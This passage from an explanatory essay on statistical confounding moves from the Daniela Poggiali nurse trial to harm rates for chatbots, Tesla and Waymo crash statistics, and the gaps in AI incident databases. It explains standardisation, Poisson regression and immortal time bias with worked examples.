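| 8 | 3,710 | 60 | 44 | 1.36 |
| 9 | 3,741 | 66 | 53 | 1.25 |

The prosecution experts called the ratio a relative risk. Poggiali's was 2.67, while the others ranged from 0.66 to 1.56. All nine worked nearly the same number of hours, so dividing by hours barely changes the comparison. Her own wing had about 39 deaths per 1,000 hours when she was on duty, compared with 12 to 20 for her colleagues.

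The two experts concluded that her presence had caused the extra deaths. Dotto and colleagues argue that the association is spurious and that other features of the ward and its records produced it.

One of their explanations is the time of day. Deaths on the ward were most common in the morning, less common in the afternoon and least common at night. The number of nurses on duty followed the same pattern, so a full-time nurse worked more mornings than nights, and more patients died while she was on duty than while she was off duty.

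The recorded times were also unreliable. Only a doctor could certify a death, and the official time of death was the time of certification, often rounded to the hour or half hour. Recorded deaths peaked at 7 a.m., when the night shift handed over to the morning shift, and just after midnight. Gill attributes both peaks to routine checks of all patients, including one at midnight because the date of death has financial and legal consequences.

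Handovers matter because Poggiali worked longer hours than her colleagues. The morning shift officially started at 7, but according to the attendance records she started 146 morning shifts at 6 and only 12 at 7. Suppose a patient dies unnoticed at 4 a.m. and a doctor certifies the death at 7. A nurse who clocked in at 6 counts as on duty for that death, while one who clocks in at 7:05 does not, even though neither was in the building when the patient died.

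The prosecution experts also pointed out that deaths fell after Poggiali left. But admissions fell too, because press coverage had made the hospital notorious, and fewer patients would have meant fewer deaths whoever was working there.

### How much the explanations explain

All of these effects probably existed, but the published figures don't show that they add up to 2.67.

If full-time nurses see more deaths because they work more mornings, the other eight nurses should have seen more too. The ward had 572 deaths in two years. If these had been spread evenly over the clock, about 118 would have fallen in the 3,616 hours that those eight nurses worked on average. They averaged 116, counting both wings, while Poggiali had 191.

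The comparison between wings is also a better control than the defence acknowledged. Anything that depends on the clock or the calendar, such as a higher risk of death in the morning, midnight paperwork or a winter flu, should raise the number of deaths in both wings. During Poggiali's hours, the whole excess was in the wing where she was working. The opposite wing had 52 deaths, well within the range of 41 to 68 for the other nurses.

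Dotto and colleagues object that the wings differed in how busy they were and how sick their patients were. Sectors A and B had about a fifth more deaths than C and D, but Poggiali divided her shifts almost evenly between the two sides. This difference alone would give her a ratio of roughly 1.1, based on each wing's yearly deaths and where she worked. Because the calculation uses yearly totals, it would miss the effect of moving her each month to whichever sector had the sickest patients.

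The remaining explanations could apply even within a nurse's own wing. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* suggests that a better nurse checks on patients more often and notices deaths sooner, so her shift records deaths that a less careful colleague would have left for the next one. Managers may also assign the most capable nurses to the sickest patients. Either could produce a higher death rate for a good nurse, but nobody has measured how large these effects were in Lugo.

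In his blog post *Daniela Poggiali*, Richard Gill describes the difference between Poggiali and her colleagues as "striking and real". He is nevertheless certain that her long hours and the anomalies in the data explain most of it, and suggests that her conscientiousness could explain some of the rest. He seems more confident than the published evidence justifies. The prosecution's claim was much worse, because it attributed everything it had not explained to killing.

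### Six verdicts

A court in Ravenna sentenced Poggiali to life in prison in March 2016 for murdering Calderoni. The judge dismissed the defence's statistical testimony as theoretical. An appeal court in Bologna acquitted her in 2017 and again in 2019, but Italy's Supreme Court annulled both acquittals. In December 2020 another court sentenced her to 30 years for murdering a second patient, Massimo Montanari, aged 95. According to Dotto and colleagues, the main evidence in that trial was the statistical analysis by the prosecution's experts.

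In October 2021 the Bologna court acquitted her of both murders. Espansione TV's *Caso Poggiali annullate assoluzioni primario e caposala* (2022) reported 13 months later that the Supreme Court would review this acquittal too. The Supreme Court upheld it in January 2023.

According to ANSA's *Morta in corsia corte Poggiali non ha ucciso nessuno* (2022), the Bologna court acquitted Poggiali mainly because scientists did not agree that the potassium test was valid. The judges also found no plausible motive and no sign that she had tampered with evidence. The ward's mortality figures mattered less to the ruling, and the court held that they could not be tied to any specific conduct. The judges concluded that Poggiali had caused no deaths.

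Dotto and colleagues had found a statistical problem in that test as well. Potassium in the fluid of the eye rises naturally after death, and Tagliaro had estimated the normal level without allowing for variation between bodies. Calderoni's level was 19 millimoles per litre 56 hours after she died. Dotto and colleagues fitted a curve to data that Tagliaro and others had published and calculated that 95% of comparable bodies would have between 9.7 and 21.8, so her level was not unusual.

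### The defence's regression

The weakest part of Dotto and colleagues' analysis is their own regression, which they think shows that the increase in deaths had nothing to do with Poggiali.

The data cover 3,885 hospital admissions, and the outcome is whether the patient died before leaving. The model is a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of death change with each variable. It includes the patient's age and sector and two variables about Poggiali. *Times* is the number of shifts she worked in the patient's sector during the patient's stay. *Present* is 1 if she was working in the same zone when a death was recorded and 0 otherwise.

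The coefficient for *Times* is −0.194, so each additional shared shift is associated with about 18% lower odds of death. They interpret this as evidence that patients were less likely to die the more she looked after them. But the model does not adjust for length of stay, and a patient has to stay alive on the ward to share more shifts with her.

Suppose a hundred patients are each due to stay ten days and share four shifts with a nurse, who fatally poisons ten of them on the first shift. *Times*, the number of shifts a patient shared with her, is 1 for the ten victims and 4 for the 90 survivors. A regression on these data would link more shifts with her to survival, so she would appear to protect patients. Epidemiologists call this mistake *immortal time bias*, because people must live long enough to get the most exposure. In real data the bias could also run the other way, if dying patients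 tended to stay longer than those who recovered.

*Present* has a more basic flaw, because it can be 1 only for a patient who died. The best-fitting coefficient is therefore infinite, and the software stops at some large number with an even larger standard error, here 20 and 313. A coefficient of 20 would multiply the odds of death several hundred million times. The p-value is almost 1 because the calculation failed, so it does not support the conclusion Dotto and colleagues draw from it, that her presence had no relation to whether a patient died. The coefficient does not show that she was dangerous either, since the variable contains the outcome it is supposed to explain.

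Including *Present* also distorts the estimate for *Times*. The model can then identify with near certainty the patients who died in Poggiali's presence, so those patients have practically no influence on the other coefficients. The estimate for *Times* therefore comes from comparing survivors with patients who died while she was away, and leaves out the deaths that the trial was about.

A second version of the model includes only the 1,293 patients who shared at least one shift with her, and it has the same two problems. Neither version supports the prosecution or the defence.

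### Following patients hour by hour

A better model would divide each patient's stay into short periods, such as hours, and record for each one whether Poggiali was on duty in that sector and whether the patient died. Research on hospital staffing already uses records of this kind, with one line per patient per shift. In the notation used for the invented ward, the model could be:

log(expected deaths) = log(patient-hours) + a + b × Poggiali present + hour of day + handover + month + sector + day of stay + severity of illness

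The offset is now patient-hours, so a full ward counts for more than a half-empty one. As in any person-time rate, patients count only until they die or leave, and here their hours are split into those with her on duty and those without. The split removes the immortal time bias. In the invented poisoner case, all ten deaths would fall in hours when she was present and none in the much larger number of hours when she was absent. The rate ratio exp(b) would then compare death rates with and without her in hours that are alike in everything else the model includes.

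Severity of illness is the hardest part to measure. For the hospital where Letby worked, Gill proposes that a small team of doctors estimate each baby's chance of dying from its condition on admission. The sum of these chances is the expected number of deaths:

expected deaths = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The standard deviation is the square root of the sum of each p × (1 − p). Twenty babies with a 2% chance each give 0.4 expected deaths. If ten of them have a 20% chance instead, expected deaths rise more than fivefold to 2.2, with a standard deviation of about 1.3, even though the number of patients is the same. The doctors would have to make their estimates without knowing which babies died or who was on duty, or the bias would return.

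The model would also need to spread each death in Lugo over the interval between the last time anyone saw the patient alive and the time a doctor certified the death, because the exact time of death is unknown. If the suspicion is poisoning, the relevant shift may be earlier than the one in which the patient died. Before anyone sees the results, the analyst has to decide how many hours to look back, because an analyst who tries several windows can pick the most incriminating one. Dotto and colleagues suspect, without proof, that the prosecution experts chose their grouping of sectors in this way.

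The model should also include the other nurses, each with her own rate, because one nurse's ratio means little unless we know how much ordinary nurses differ. Even without Poggiali, the highest ratio in the table is more than twice the lowest, and some of that spread may come from lasting differences among the nurses and among their patients.

Much of this could be done with the hospital's records of shifts, admissions and deaths, but those records do not show why a nurse was working in a particular sector with particular patients. Gill writes in his blog post that the defence never learned how the hospital allocated nurses or patients, and he doubts anyone will. If managers sent Poggiali to the sickest patients, and the records do not show how sick they were, even the hour-by-hour model would attribute some of their deaths to her.

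## How the mix of use can make an AI product look dangerous or safe

A product can have a high harm rate because people use it at riskier times, much as the nurse on the invented ward saw more deaths because she worked mornings. An invented example shows how large this effect could be for chatbots.

Suppose that a companion app and a general assistant are equally safe. In both, every million hours of use by people in distress lead to 20 harm reports, and every million hours of other use lead to one. People use the app for 10 million hours a year and the assistant for 200 million. People in distress account for 40% of the app's hours and 2% of the assistant's.

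| | Companion app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in distress | 4 million | 4 million |
| Ordinary hours | 6 million | 196 million |
| Reports from hours in distress | 80 | 80 |
| Reports from ordinary hours | 6 | 196 |
| All reports | 86 | 276 |
| Reports per million hours | 8.6 | 1.38 |

An hour in distress carries the same risk in either product, and the same is true of an ordinary hour, so moving every user from the app to the assistant would not prevent any reports. Counting reports alone wrongly makes the assistant look more dangerous, because it has over three times as many, while dividing by hours wrongly makes the app look more dangerous, because its rate is 6.2 times as high.

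The size of the false link depends on how much riskier the distressed hours are and how unevenly the two products share them. If R is the risk of a distressed hour relative to an ordinary one, and p is the share of a product's hours spent in distress, then for two equally safe products:

rate ratio = (1 + (R − 1) × p for the app) ÷ (1 + (R − 1) × p for the assistant)

With R = 20, this gives 8.6 ÷ 1.38, or 6.2. If distressed hours were only three times as risky, the ratio would be 1.7. The ratio can never exceed R or the app's share of distressed hours divided by the assistant's. An analyst who finds a sixfold difference and has good reason to think distressed hours are at most four times as risky can conclude that distress alone did not produce it.

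### Giving both products the same mix

*Standardisation* recalculates the two rates as if both products had the same mix of hours. Using the assistant's mix, the app's rate would be:

0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.38 reports per million hours

That is the assistant's own rate, so the rate ratio falls from 6.2 to 1. If we used the app's mix instead, both products would have a rate of 8.6.

Sometimes an analyst knows how many reports the app had but not which hours they came from. The analyst can still calculate how many reports to expect by applying the assistant's rates to the app's hours, a method epidemiologists call *indirect standardisation*. Here, 4 million distressed hours and 6 million ordinary hours give 80 + 6 = 86 expected reports, the same as the actual number.

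The choice of mix matters when a product is worse for some users than for others. Suppose the app doubles the risk for people in distress, to 40 reports per million hours, and makes no difference to anyone else. It would then have 166 reports and a crude rate 12 times the assistant's. The ratio is 1.3 when standardised to the assistant's mix, because few of the assistant's users are in distress, and 1.9 when standardised to the app's own mix. The lower figure estimates how much the report rate among the assistant's users would rise if they switched to the app. The higher one compares the rate among the app's users with the rate they would have had on the assistant. The separate ratios, 2 for hours in distress and 1 for ordinary hours, are more informative than either.

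### Adding distress to the regression

The Poisson model can make the same correction. Instead of one row of data for each product, it now needs two, one for distressed hours and one for ordinary hours:

log(expected reports) = log(hours) + a + b × app + c × distress

*App* is 1 for the companion app and 0 for the assistant, and *distress* is 1 for distressed hours. With the original figures, the rate ratio between distressed and other hours, exp(c), is 20. The rate ratio between the products, exp(b), is 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.75 to 1.34.

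Without the distress term, the model gives a rate ratio of 6.2, with an interval from 4.9 to 7.9. The interval is narrow, but it covers only random variation in the counts. Ten times as much data would narrow it further without moving the estimate closer to 1.

If the app doubles the risk only for people in distress, a model with a single b gives a ratio of about 1.8 for everyone, even though ordinary hours are no riskier on the app. Adding a term d × app × distress allows a separate ratio for each kind of hour, which is exp(b) = 1 for ordinary hours and exp(b + d) = 2 for hours of distress.

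Real users differ in more than distress, and each new variable multiplies the number of strata. Three levels of distress, five age groups and a split between day and night make 30 strata, so the app's 86 reports average fewer than three per stratum. Regression works better than standardisation here because the analyst can assume that the effects of distress, age and time of day multiply, and so doesn't need a reliable rate for each stratum. That assumption may be wrong, and the analyst will rarely be able to tell from so few reports.

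### The figures a company would need to publish

Both methods need the number of hours for each combination of product and stratum, not just separate totals for products and strata. Suppose we know that people spent 10 million hours with the app and 200 million with the assistant, and that they were in distress during 8 million of those 210 million hours. The app could account for any share of the 8 million hours, from none to all. At the rates in the example, we would expect from 10 to 162 reports about the app, depending on that share. The actual 86 reports could therefore be more than eight times the expected number or about half of it.

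The hours also need labels that do not depend on the outcome. If reviewers classify a conversation as distressed because it ended in self-harm, harm will concentrate in distressed hours by definition. Even with perfect labels, the example assumes that harms are equally likely to be reported for both products and that the app did not cause the distress.

OpenAI's disclosures about ChatGPT fall well short of this. It reported that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning, which is a share of users, not of hours. Those users account for 0.15% of ChatGPT's hours if they spend as long on it as everyone else, and about 0.75% if they spend five times as long. Only some of those hours would be spent in crisis, and many people in distress show no sign of suicidal planning. A comparison with Character AI would need the same measurement for that product, not just a count of its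 monthly users.

### Autopilot on the freeway

Carmakers have better data because cars record where they drive. Tesla's Autopilot steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes with and without Autopilot. Drivers mostly used Autopilot on freeways, which have no junctions and few pedestrians.

Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, examined the eleven quarters from July 2018 to March 2021. On average, Teslas on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than Teslas driven manually with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

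Tesla did not break down its crashes or miles by road type, so Goodall took both breakdowns from other studies. The miles came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, driven mostly in and around Boston. Roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, which he treated as freeways, made up 93% of the distance on Autopilot but 30% of the distance in manual driving. For crash risk, he used a US study that recorded about 3,500 people driving their own cars. They had 386 crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, 2.01 times as many.

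The first quarter of 2021 shows how the correction works. Tesla's figures come to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot and 48.8 in manual driving, a 51% difference. If f is the crash rate on freeways, the rate on other roads is 2.01 × f, and each overall rate is a weighted average of the two:

Autopilot: 23.9 = 0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 1.07f, so f = 22.3

Manual: 48.8 = 0.30f + 0.70 × 2.01f = 1.71f, so f = 28.6

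On freeways, Autopilot's estimated crash rate was 22% lower, not 51%. Goodall then converted both rates to the national mix of 28% freeway miles, but this didn't change the comparison because he assumed the same 2.01 for both kinds of driving. Over all eleven quarters, the average reduction shrank from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate.

Dividing 1.07 by 1.71 gives 0.63. A system exactly as safe as the drivers it replaced would therefore have had a 37% lower crash rate only because of where people switched it on.

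The preprint's abstract describes a comparison of Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles, on the car industry's scale of automation, but the body puts Autopilot at Level 2 and active safety features at Level 1. The body is right, since Autopilot requires constant supervision and Level 3 systems do not.

The 10% is also fragile because it depends heavily on the 2.01, which covers a much broader set of crashes than Tesla counted. Tesla included only crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint. Goodall's source gives airbag crash rates of 29 per 100 million miles on freeways and 26 elsewhere. Using those rates would put Autopilot's advantage at 47%, but they are based on the equivalent of about nine crashes.

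Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier the company prepared for regulatory approval in Europe, gives much larger numbers. In manual driving in North America in 2025, crashes that set off airbags or similar restraints were 3.5 times as frequent per mile off the highway as on it. With that ratio, Goodall's method would give Autopilot a crash rate about a third higher than the manual rate. This is not a better estimate than Goodall's, because the roads and years do not match his. But any ratio above about 2.3 removes Autopilot's advantage.

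Goodall also adjusted for age. Tesla owners were concentrated between the ages of 50 and 70, and reweighting them to match the age mix of all US drivers raised their estimated crash rates by about 11%. This adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with other cars, but it makes little difference when comparing Autopilot with manual driving, because he had to assume that the same people did both.

### A baseline that moved

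A year later, Lennox, Scully and colleagues (2024) at the consultancy Exponent applied Goodall's method to newer Tesla data in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*. They adjusted the manual crash rate to reflect freeway driving and found that Autopilot's rate was significantly lower (p = 0.027). The gap widened over time.

By then, however, Tesla had revised its past reports. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the old and new versions. In January 2023 Tesla merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features. It also removed duplicates and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. Autopilot's crash rate fell by only 3.6% on average.

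The manual rate is harder to explain. It had averaged 48.7 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 69.7 without them. Automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive, so nearly all manual miles should count as miles with active safety features, and the merged rate should be close to 48.7. Instead it was 71.3. Goodall considered several explanations, including missing data and a change in how crashes were classified, but could not settle on one.

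Lennox and colleagues downloaded their data in May 2023, after the revision. Dividing by 1.71 to get a freeway rate, as before, turns the old manual average of 48.7 into about 29 and the new one of 71.3 into about 42. Much of the advantage they found may therefore come from Tesla's change of baseline, a possibility their p-value does not account for.

### Waymo and the streets it drives on

Waymo compares the crash rates of its driverless robotaxis with those of human-driven cars. In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) argued that the comparison should match region, type of road and type of vehicle. They also noted that weather, traffic and time of day affect crash rates. Earlier studies had not adjusted for these, mostly because nobody had recorded human driving miles in enough detail. Similarly,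 an analyst of chatbots can't adjust for differences in use when a company publishes only total hours.

*From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) gives separate benchmarks for freeways and surface streets, meaning all other roads, in five US urban areas. Injury crash rates were 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on surface streets. Comparing a robotaxi with the average for all roads therefore makes it look too safe on freeways and too dangerous on surface streets. Location made an even bigger difference, as human drivers had 2.4 injury crashes per million miles on Atlanta's freeways, compared with 0.7 on Phoenix's.

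By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77.

The 3.77 comes from indirect standardisation. In San Francisco the human rate was 6.71 crashes per million miles, and Waymo drove 82.4 million miles in the Bay Area, which gives 553 expected crashes. In Phoenix the rate was 1.95 over 92.1 million miles, which gives 180. Adding Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta brings the total to about 1,024 expected crashes, and Waymo had about 183. The company also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, because Waymo's freeway mileage is still too small to assess.

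Another adjustment accounts for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported nationally, though the share may differ from city to city. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo's 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag does not use the adjustment.

The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the public data on human mileage are annual averages. Quartz (2026) overstated how closely the two groups are matched when it described an earlier version of the results as a comparison with people driving identical routes during the same timeframe. But time of day could explain the whole difference only if human drivers crashed 5.6 times less often in the conditions in which Waymo operates than they do on average in the same places. That is hard to believe,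 especially since crash rates are generally higher late at night, when taxis are often busy.

A fairer objection is that the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. To account for old cars, an insurance study cited by Waymo compared its robotaxis with cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Property damage claims were 86% lower for the robotaxis, close to the 88% reduction against all cars. Quartz reported analysts' concern that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped. This limits where the result applies but doesn't undermine the comparison on those roads.

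### Tesla's eightfold claim

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets but still needs a driver to supervise it. Electrek reported in 2026 that Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference.

Most of it disappears in a comparison with other Teslas. The European dossier gives miles and major collisions (those that set off airbags or similar restraints) for each type of road. These are the 2025 figures for North America, with manual driving limited to Teslas that have active safety features:

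| | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | Manual collisions per million miles | FSD collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 46% | 63% | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Main through roads | 10% | 11% | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Busy town streets | 33% | 22% | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Local streets | 11% | 4% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Overall, FSD's collision rate was 61% lower than the manual rate. FSD had 382 collisions, but at the manual rates its mix of roads would have produced about 753, so the reduction on comparable roads was 49%. Standardising to the manual mix gives 48%. Tesla has the counts that Goodall had to take from other sources, and adjusting with them gives roughly a twofold difference, compared with the eightfold difference in the headline.

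The headline also compares two different kinds of crash. For the US average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. A car can need towing without its airbags going off, so the average includes some crashes Tesla would leave out of its own figures. Tesla also gives separate US averages for highways and other roads. Government data do not divide collisions this way, so Tesla splits the overall average using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet. This assumes that the gap between road types is the same for other drivers as for Tesla owners.

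In November 2025, the safety engineer Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, listed many other problems with the report Tesla had just published. The average American car is over 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new car has. The worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before it, while the US regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Koopman concluded that the report showed nothing useful about FSD's safety, and that a fair comparison might even find FSD more dangerous.

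The dossier addresses some of these objections by comparing Teslas using FSD with manually driven Teslas on four types of road. But it keeps the five-second window, and its FSD figures cover only cars with newer computers, while the manual figures appear to include older ones. Tesla also acknowledges that it did not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. Koopman's objection about "easy miles" therefore still applies, because drivers may use FSD in good conditions and take over in bad ones.

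Even a moderate tendency of this kind could produce most of the 49%. As an invented example, suppose that on a given type of road, difficult miles are five times as risky as easy ones and make up 30% of manual driving but only 5% of driving with FSD. If FSD made no difference to safety, its collision rate would still be 45% lower. Waymo's result is less vulnerable to this problem because the difference is much larger and because its cars have no driver to take over when conditions get hard.

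The mix can also make a Tesla product look bad. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla's robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers by Tesla's own metrics. If robotaxis stay mainly on city streets and the human figure covers all roads, part of the gap comes from the difference in roads. That difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the injury crash rates of Scanlon and colleagues differ by at most 2.8-fold between surface streets and freeways, and by less between surface streets and an average for all roads. Reporting may explain some of the rest, since robotaxi operators in the US must report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, while about 60% of human drivers' crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police.

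## The case that harm reports cannot support a rate

For most AI products, both the harm count and the hours of use in a harm rate come from very incomplete sources. Only some harms are ever publicly reported, and companies decide which usage figures to publish. Standardisation and regression cannot recover the missing harms or hours. Sceptics argue that the resulting rate can be too high or too low by an amount nobody can estimate, and that reporting it with decimal places makes it look like a measurement.

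Driverless cars are a good place to test this argument, because California makes companies report collisions whether or not the press is interested.

### Incident entries against compulsory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025. It compares them with the collision reports that companies testing such cars must send to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. The comparison starts in January 2019 and, by the paper's count, covers 85 months. The database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in over half of the months, while the DMV received up to 22 reports a month.

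The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing two months for slow news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases modelled on the phases of an epidemic, from "No Evidenced Occurrence" to "Rare and Mitigated", using the number of events and the recent trend. The two series got the same label in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the agreement that chance leaves available:

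kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Counts in the incident database do not always follow the number of collision reports. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise had been filing six to eight collision reports a month, and after the suspension it filed almost none. In the incident database, the monthly count for all companies was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. That rise could easily be due to chance, but Abraham and colleagues attribute it to a burst of press coverage.

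These results weigh against using the database alone, though less than they seem to. The 46 months without a database incident could never match, because the DMV received at least one report every month and so its data never got the label "No Evidenced Occurrence". The labels could agree in only 39 months, and they did in 13 of those, compared with about eight expected by chance.

Small numbers also limit the correlation. Suppose that collisions average ten a month with a standard deviation of five, and that each has a 7% chance of entering the database, regardless of how newsworthy it is. The expected correlation is then:

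√(0.07 × 25 ÷ (0.93 × 10 + 0.07 × 25)) ≈ 0.4

Here 25 is the variance of the monthly collision counts. Even a fair sample would follow the full record only loosely, because with fewer than one incident a month, most of the variation is due to chance.

The number of months also doesn't match the dates, since January 2019 to February 2025 is 74 months, not 85. If the extra eleven months came after the incident series ended, they would have counted as months without incidents and made the agreement look worse.

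### Different places, vehicles and miles

A larger problem is that the two series don't cover the same events, and the mileage that Abraham and colleagues use as exposure covers something different again:

| | Database incidents | Collision reports | Miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Several jurisdictions | California | California |
| Vehicles | Driverless cars, but also Teslas with driver assistance | Cars with a testing permit | Cars with a testing permit |
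| Who was driving | Software, often with human supervision | Software or a test driver | Software |
| Commercial robotaxi service | Included | Reports not required | Not included |
| What qualifies | An alleged harm or near harm | Property damage, injury or death | Any test mile on public roads |

Of the three incidents the researchers rate most serious, only the Cruise dragging was a driverless car crash. The other two were the Waze navigation app's involvement in routing drivers during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver assistance. The fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car happened in Arizona, so it could not appear in California's records.

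The compulsory record has its own gaps. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Collisions* applies only to cars operating under a testing permit, and it covers them even when a person is driving. In *Mixed Messages on MaaS Market Readiness*, the market-research firm IDTechEx found that 288 of the nearly 550 collisions reported for 2019 to 2023 happened in autonomous mode. In almost half, a test driver was driving. The 793 reports that Abraham and colleagues analysed appear to include both kinds of collision.

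The correlation of 0.123 therefore doesn't measure how well the database covers driverless crashes in California. Some of the disagreement comes from selective news coverage and some from comparing different things, and the published figures don't show how much comes from each. That weakens this evidence for the sceptics. Still, driverless cars are better documented than almost any other AI product, and even their incident, collision and mileage data don't match.

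### Does growth explain the counts?

Abraham and colleagues divided 39 database incidents by the 23.4 million test miles that companies drove in California from December 2020 to November 2024, and got a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly rate fell by an average of 0.023 per month, while the raw counts stayed roughly flat. They conclude that the growth of driverless services, not increasing risk, explains the number of incidents.

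The fall has a p-value of 0.274, so chance could easily have produced it. The corresponding 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.065 incidents per million miles each month to a rise of about 0.019. A rise of 0.019 a month would have added 0.9 incidents per million miles over the four years, more than half the average rate.

The flat raw count is also uncertain. For the whole period since 2014, one analysis in the paper finds no clear trend, while another finds that incidents rose by 44% every 37 months (p = 0.007). An appendix on deepfakes also mentions a steep fall for autonomous vehicles.

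The miles in their denominator did not grow much either. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) reports that companies drove a record 9.07 million test miles in the year to November 2023, about 3.3 million more than the year before. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) puts the next year's total at 4.5 million. Subtracting these three years from the 23.4 million total leaves about 4 million for the first year. Annual test mileage therefore more than doubled, then fell almost to its starting level.

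Driverless service grew, but mostly in miles that the test reports leave out. EVMagz's *California autonomous vehicle testing declines amid industry consolidation* links the drop in test miles to Cruise's suspension and Waymo's move from testing to commercial service. In *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim used figures from another state agency to calculate that Waymo's commercial robotaxis drove 86.3 million miles in California between August 2023 and December 2025. Mileage grew by about 15% a month. If that growth rate was steady, Waymo drove roughly 12 million of those miles before December 2024, including about 11 million in the 12 months before that date.

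Adding 12 million miles would lower the four-year rate from 1.67 to about 1.1 incidents per million. It would also make the fall steeper, because nearly all the missing miles are from the end of the period. So the researchers' conclusion may well be right, but their figures don't establish it, and removing the Tesla and out-of-state incidents from the numerator could change the trend again.

For the final year alone, the missing miles matter much more. Test mileage was 4.5 million out of perhaps 16 million, so dividing all incidents by test miles would give a rate about 3.5 times too high. In general:

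measured rate = true rate ÷ share of exposure counted

Counting every mile can also be a mistake. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars carried a passenger for only 54% of their miles. The empty miles should be counted in a rate of pedestrian injuries but not in a rate of passenger injuries.

California's figures should improve. In February 2026 the DMV said it expected to finalise new rules that year, and the proposed rules would require mileage from commercial service as well as testing (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026). The department's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing* page now has a template for reporting vehicle miles, but no comparable form exists for hours spent with a companion app.

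### What gets a harm into a database

Whether a harm enters the AI Incident Database depends largely on whether it makes the news. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that the database had 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with between one and 58 reports per incident. Counting incidents instead of reports removes the effect of heavy coverage, but it still misses harms that no journalist covered. A chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm is likely to make the news if the family speaks out, but a homework tool that teaches thousands of children the wrong method for long division probably won't.

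Companies see many harms that journalists miss, but they rarely publish them. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents to the filings that US-listed companies make for investors. The companies had reported only 33 of these incidents (1.7%) in their filings. They had warned in general terms about the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include a harm in their filings when it could cost them money. These percentages are not reporting probabilities, because they describe incidents that had already reached a public database, but they show how much disclosure can vary by type of harm.

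A family that sues creates a public record and often a news story. But McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the threat of lawsuits also discourages companies from writing harms down, since the other side may obtain those records in court. McGregor cites a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending. If lawyers concentrate on companion apps, those apps could have more harm reports than other products but less evidence to check them against, because their makers would be more careful about what they put in writing.

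The language of the sources also affects how many incidents are counted. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents involving children from three databases that rely mostly on English-language sources. An app popular mainly in Brazil or Indonesia could have a low report rate only because few of the stories about it are in English. Counts also vary widely between databases. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the incidents and the AI Incident Database only 47, although removing duplicates may have reduced the smaller number.

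Database editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Allmendinger and colleagues treat an ongoing episode, together with any later lawsuits and investigations, as a single incident. This avoids duplicates, but a robotaxi crash with one victim and an app feature that harms 500 people over a year can each count as one incident. If editors record the 500 cases separately, the app's rate goes up 500-fold with no change in harm. Jiao and colleagues warn that databases may instead list related events from one platform as separate incidents.

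### Harms without an event

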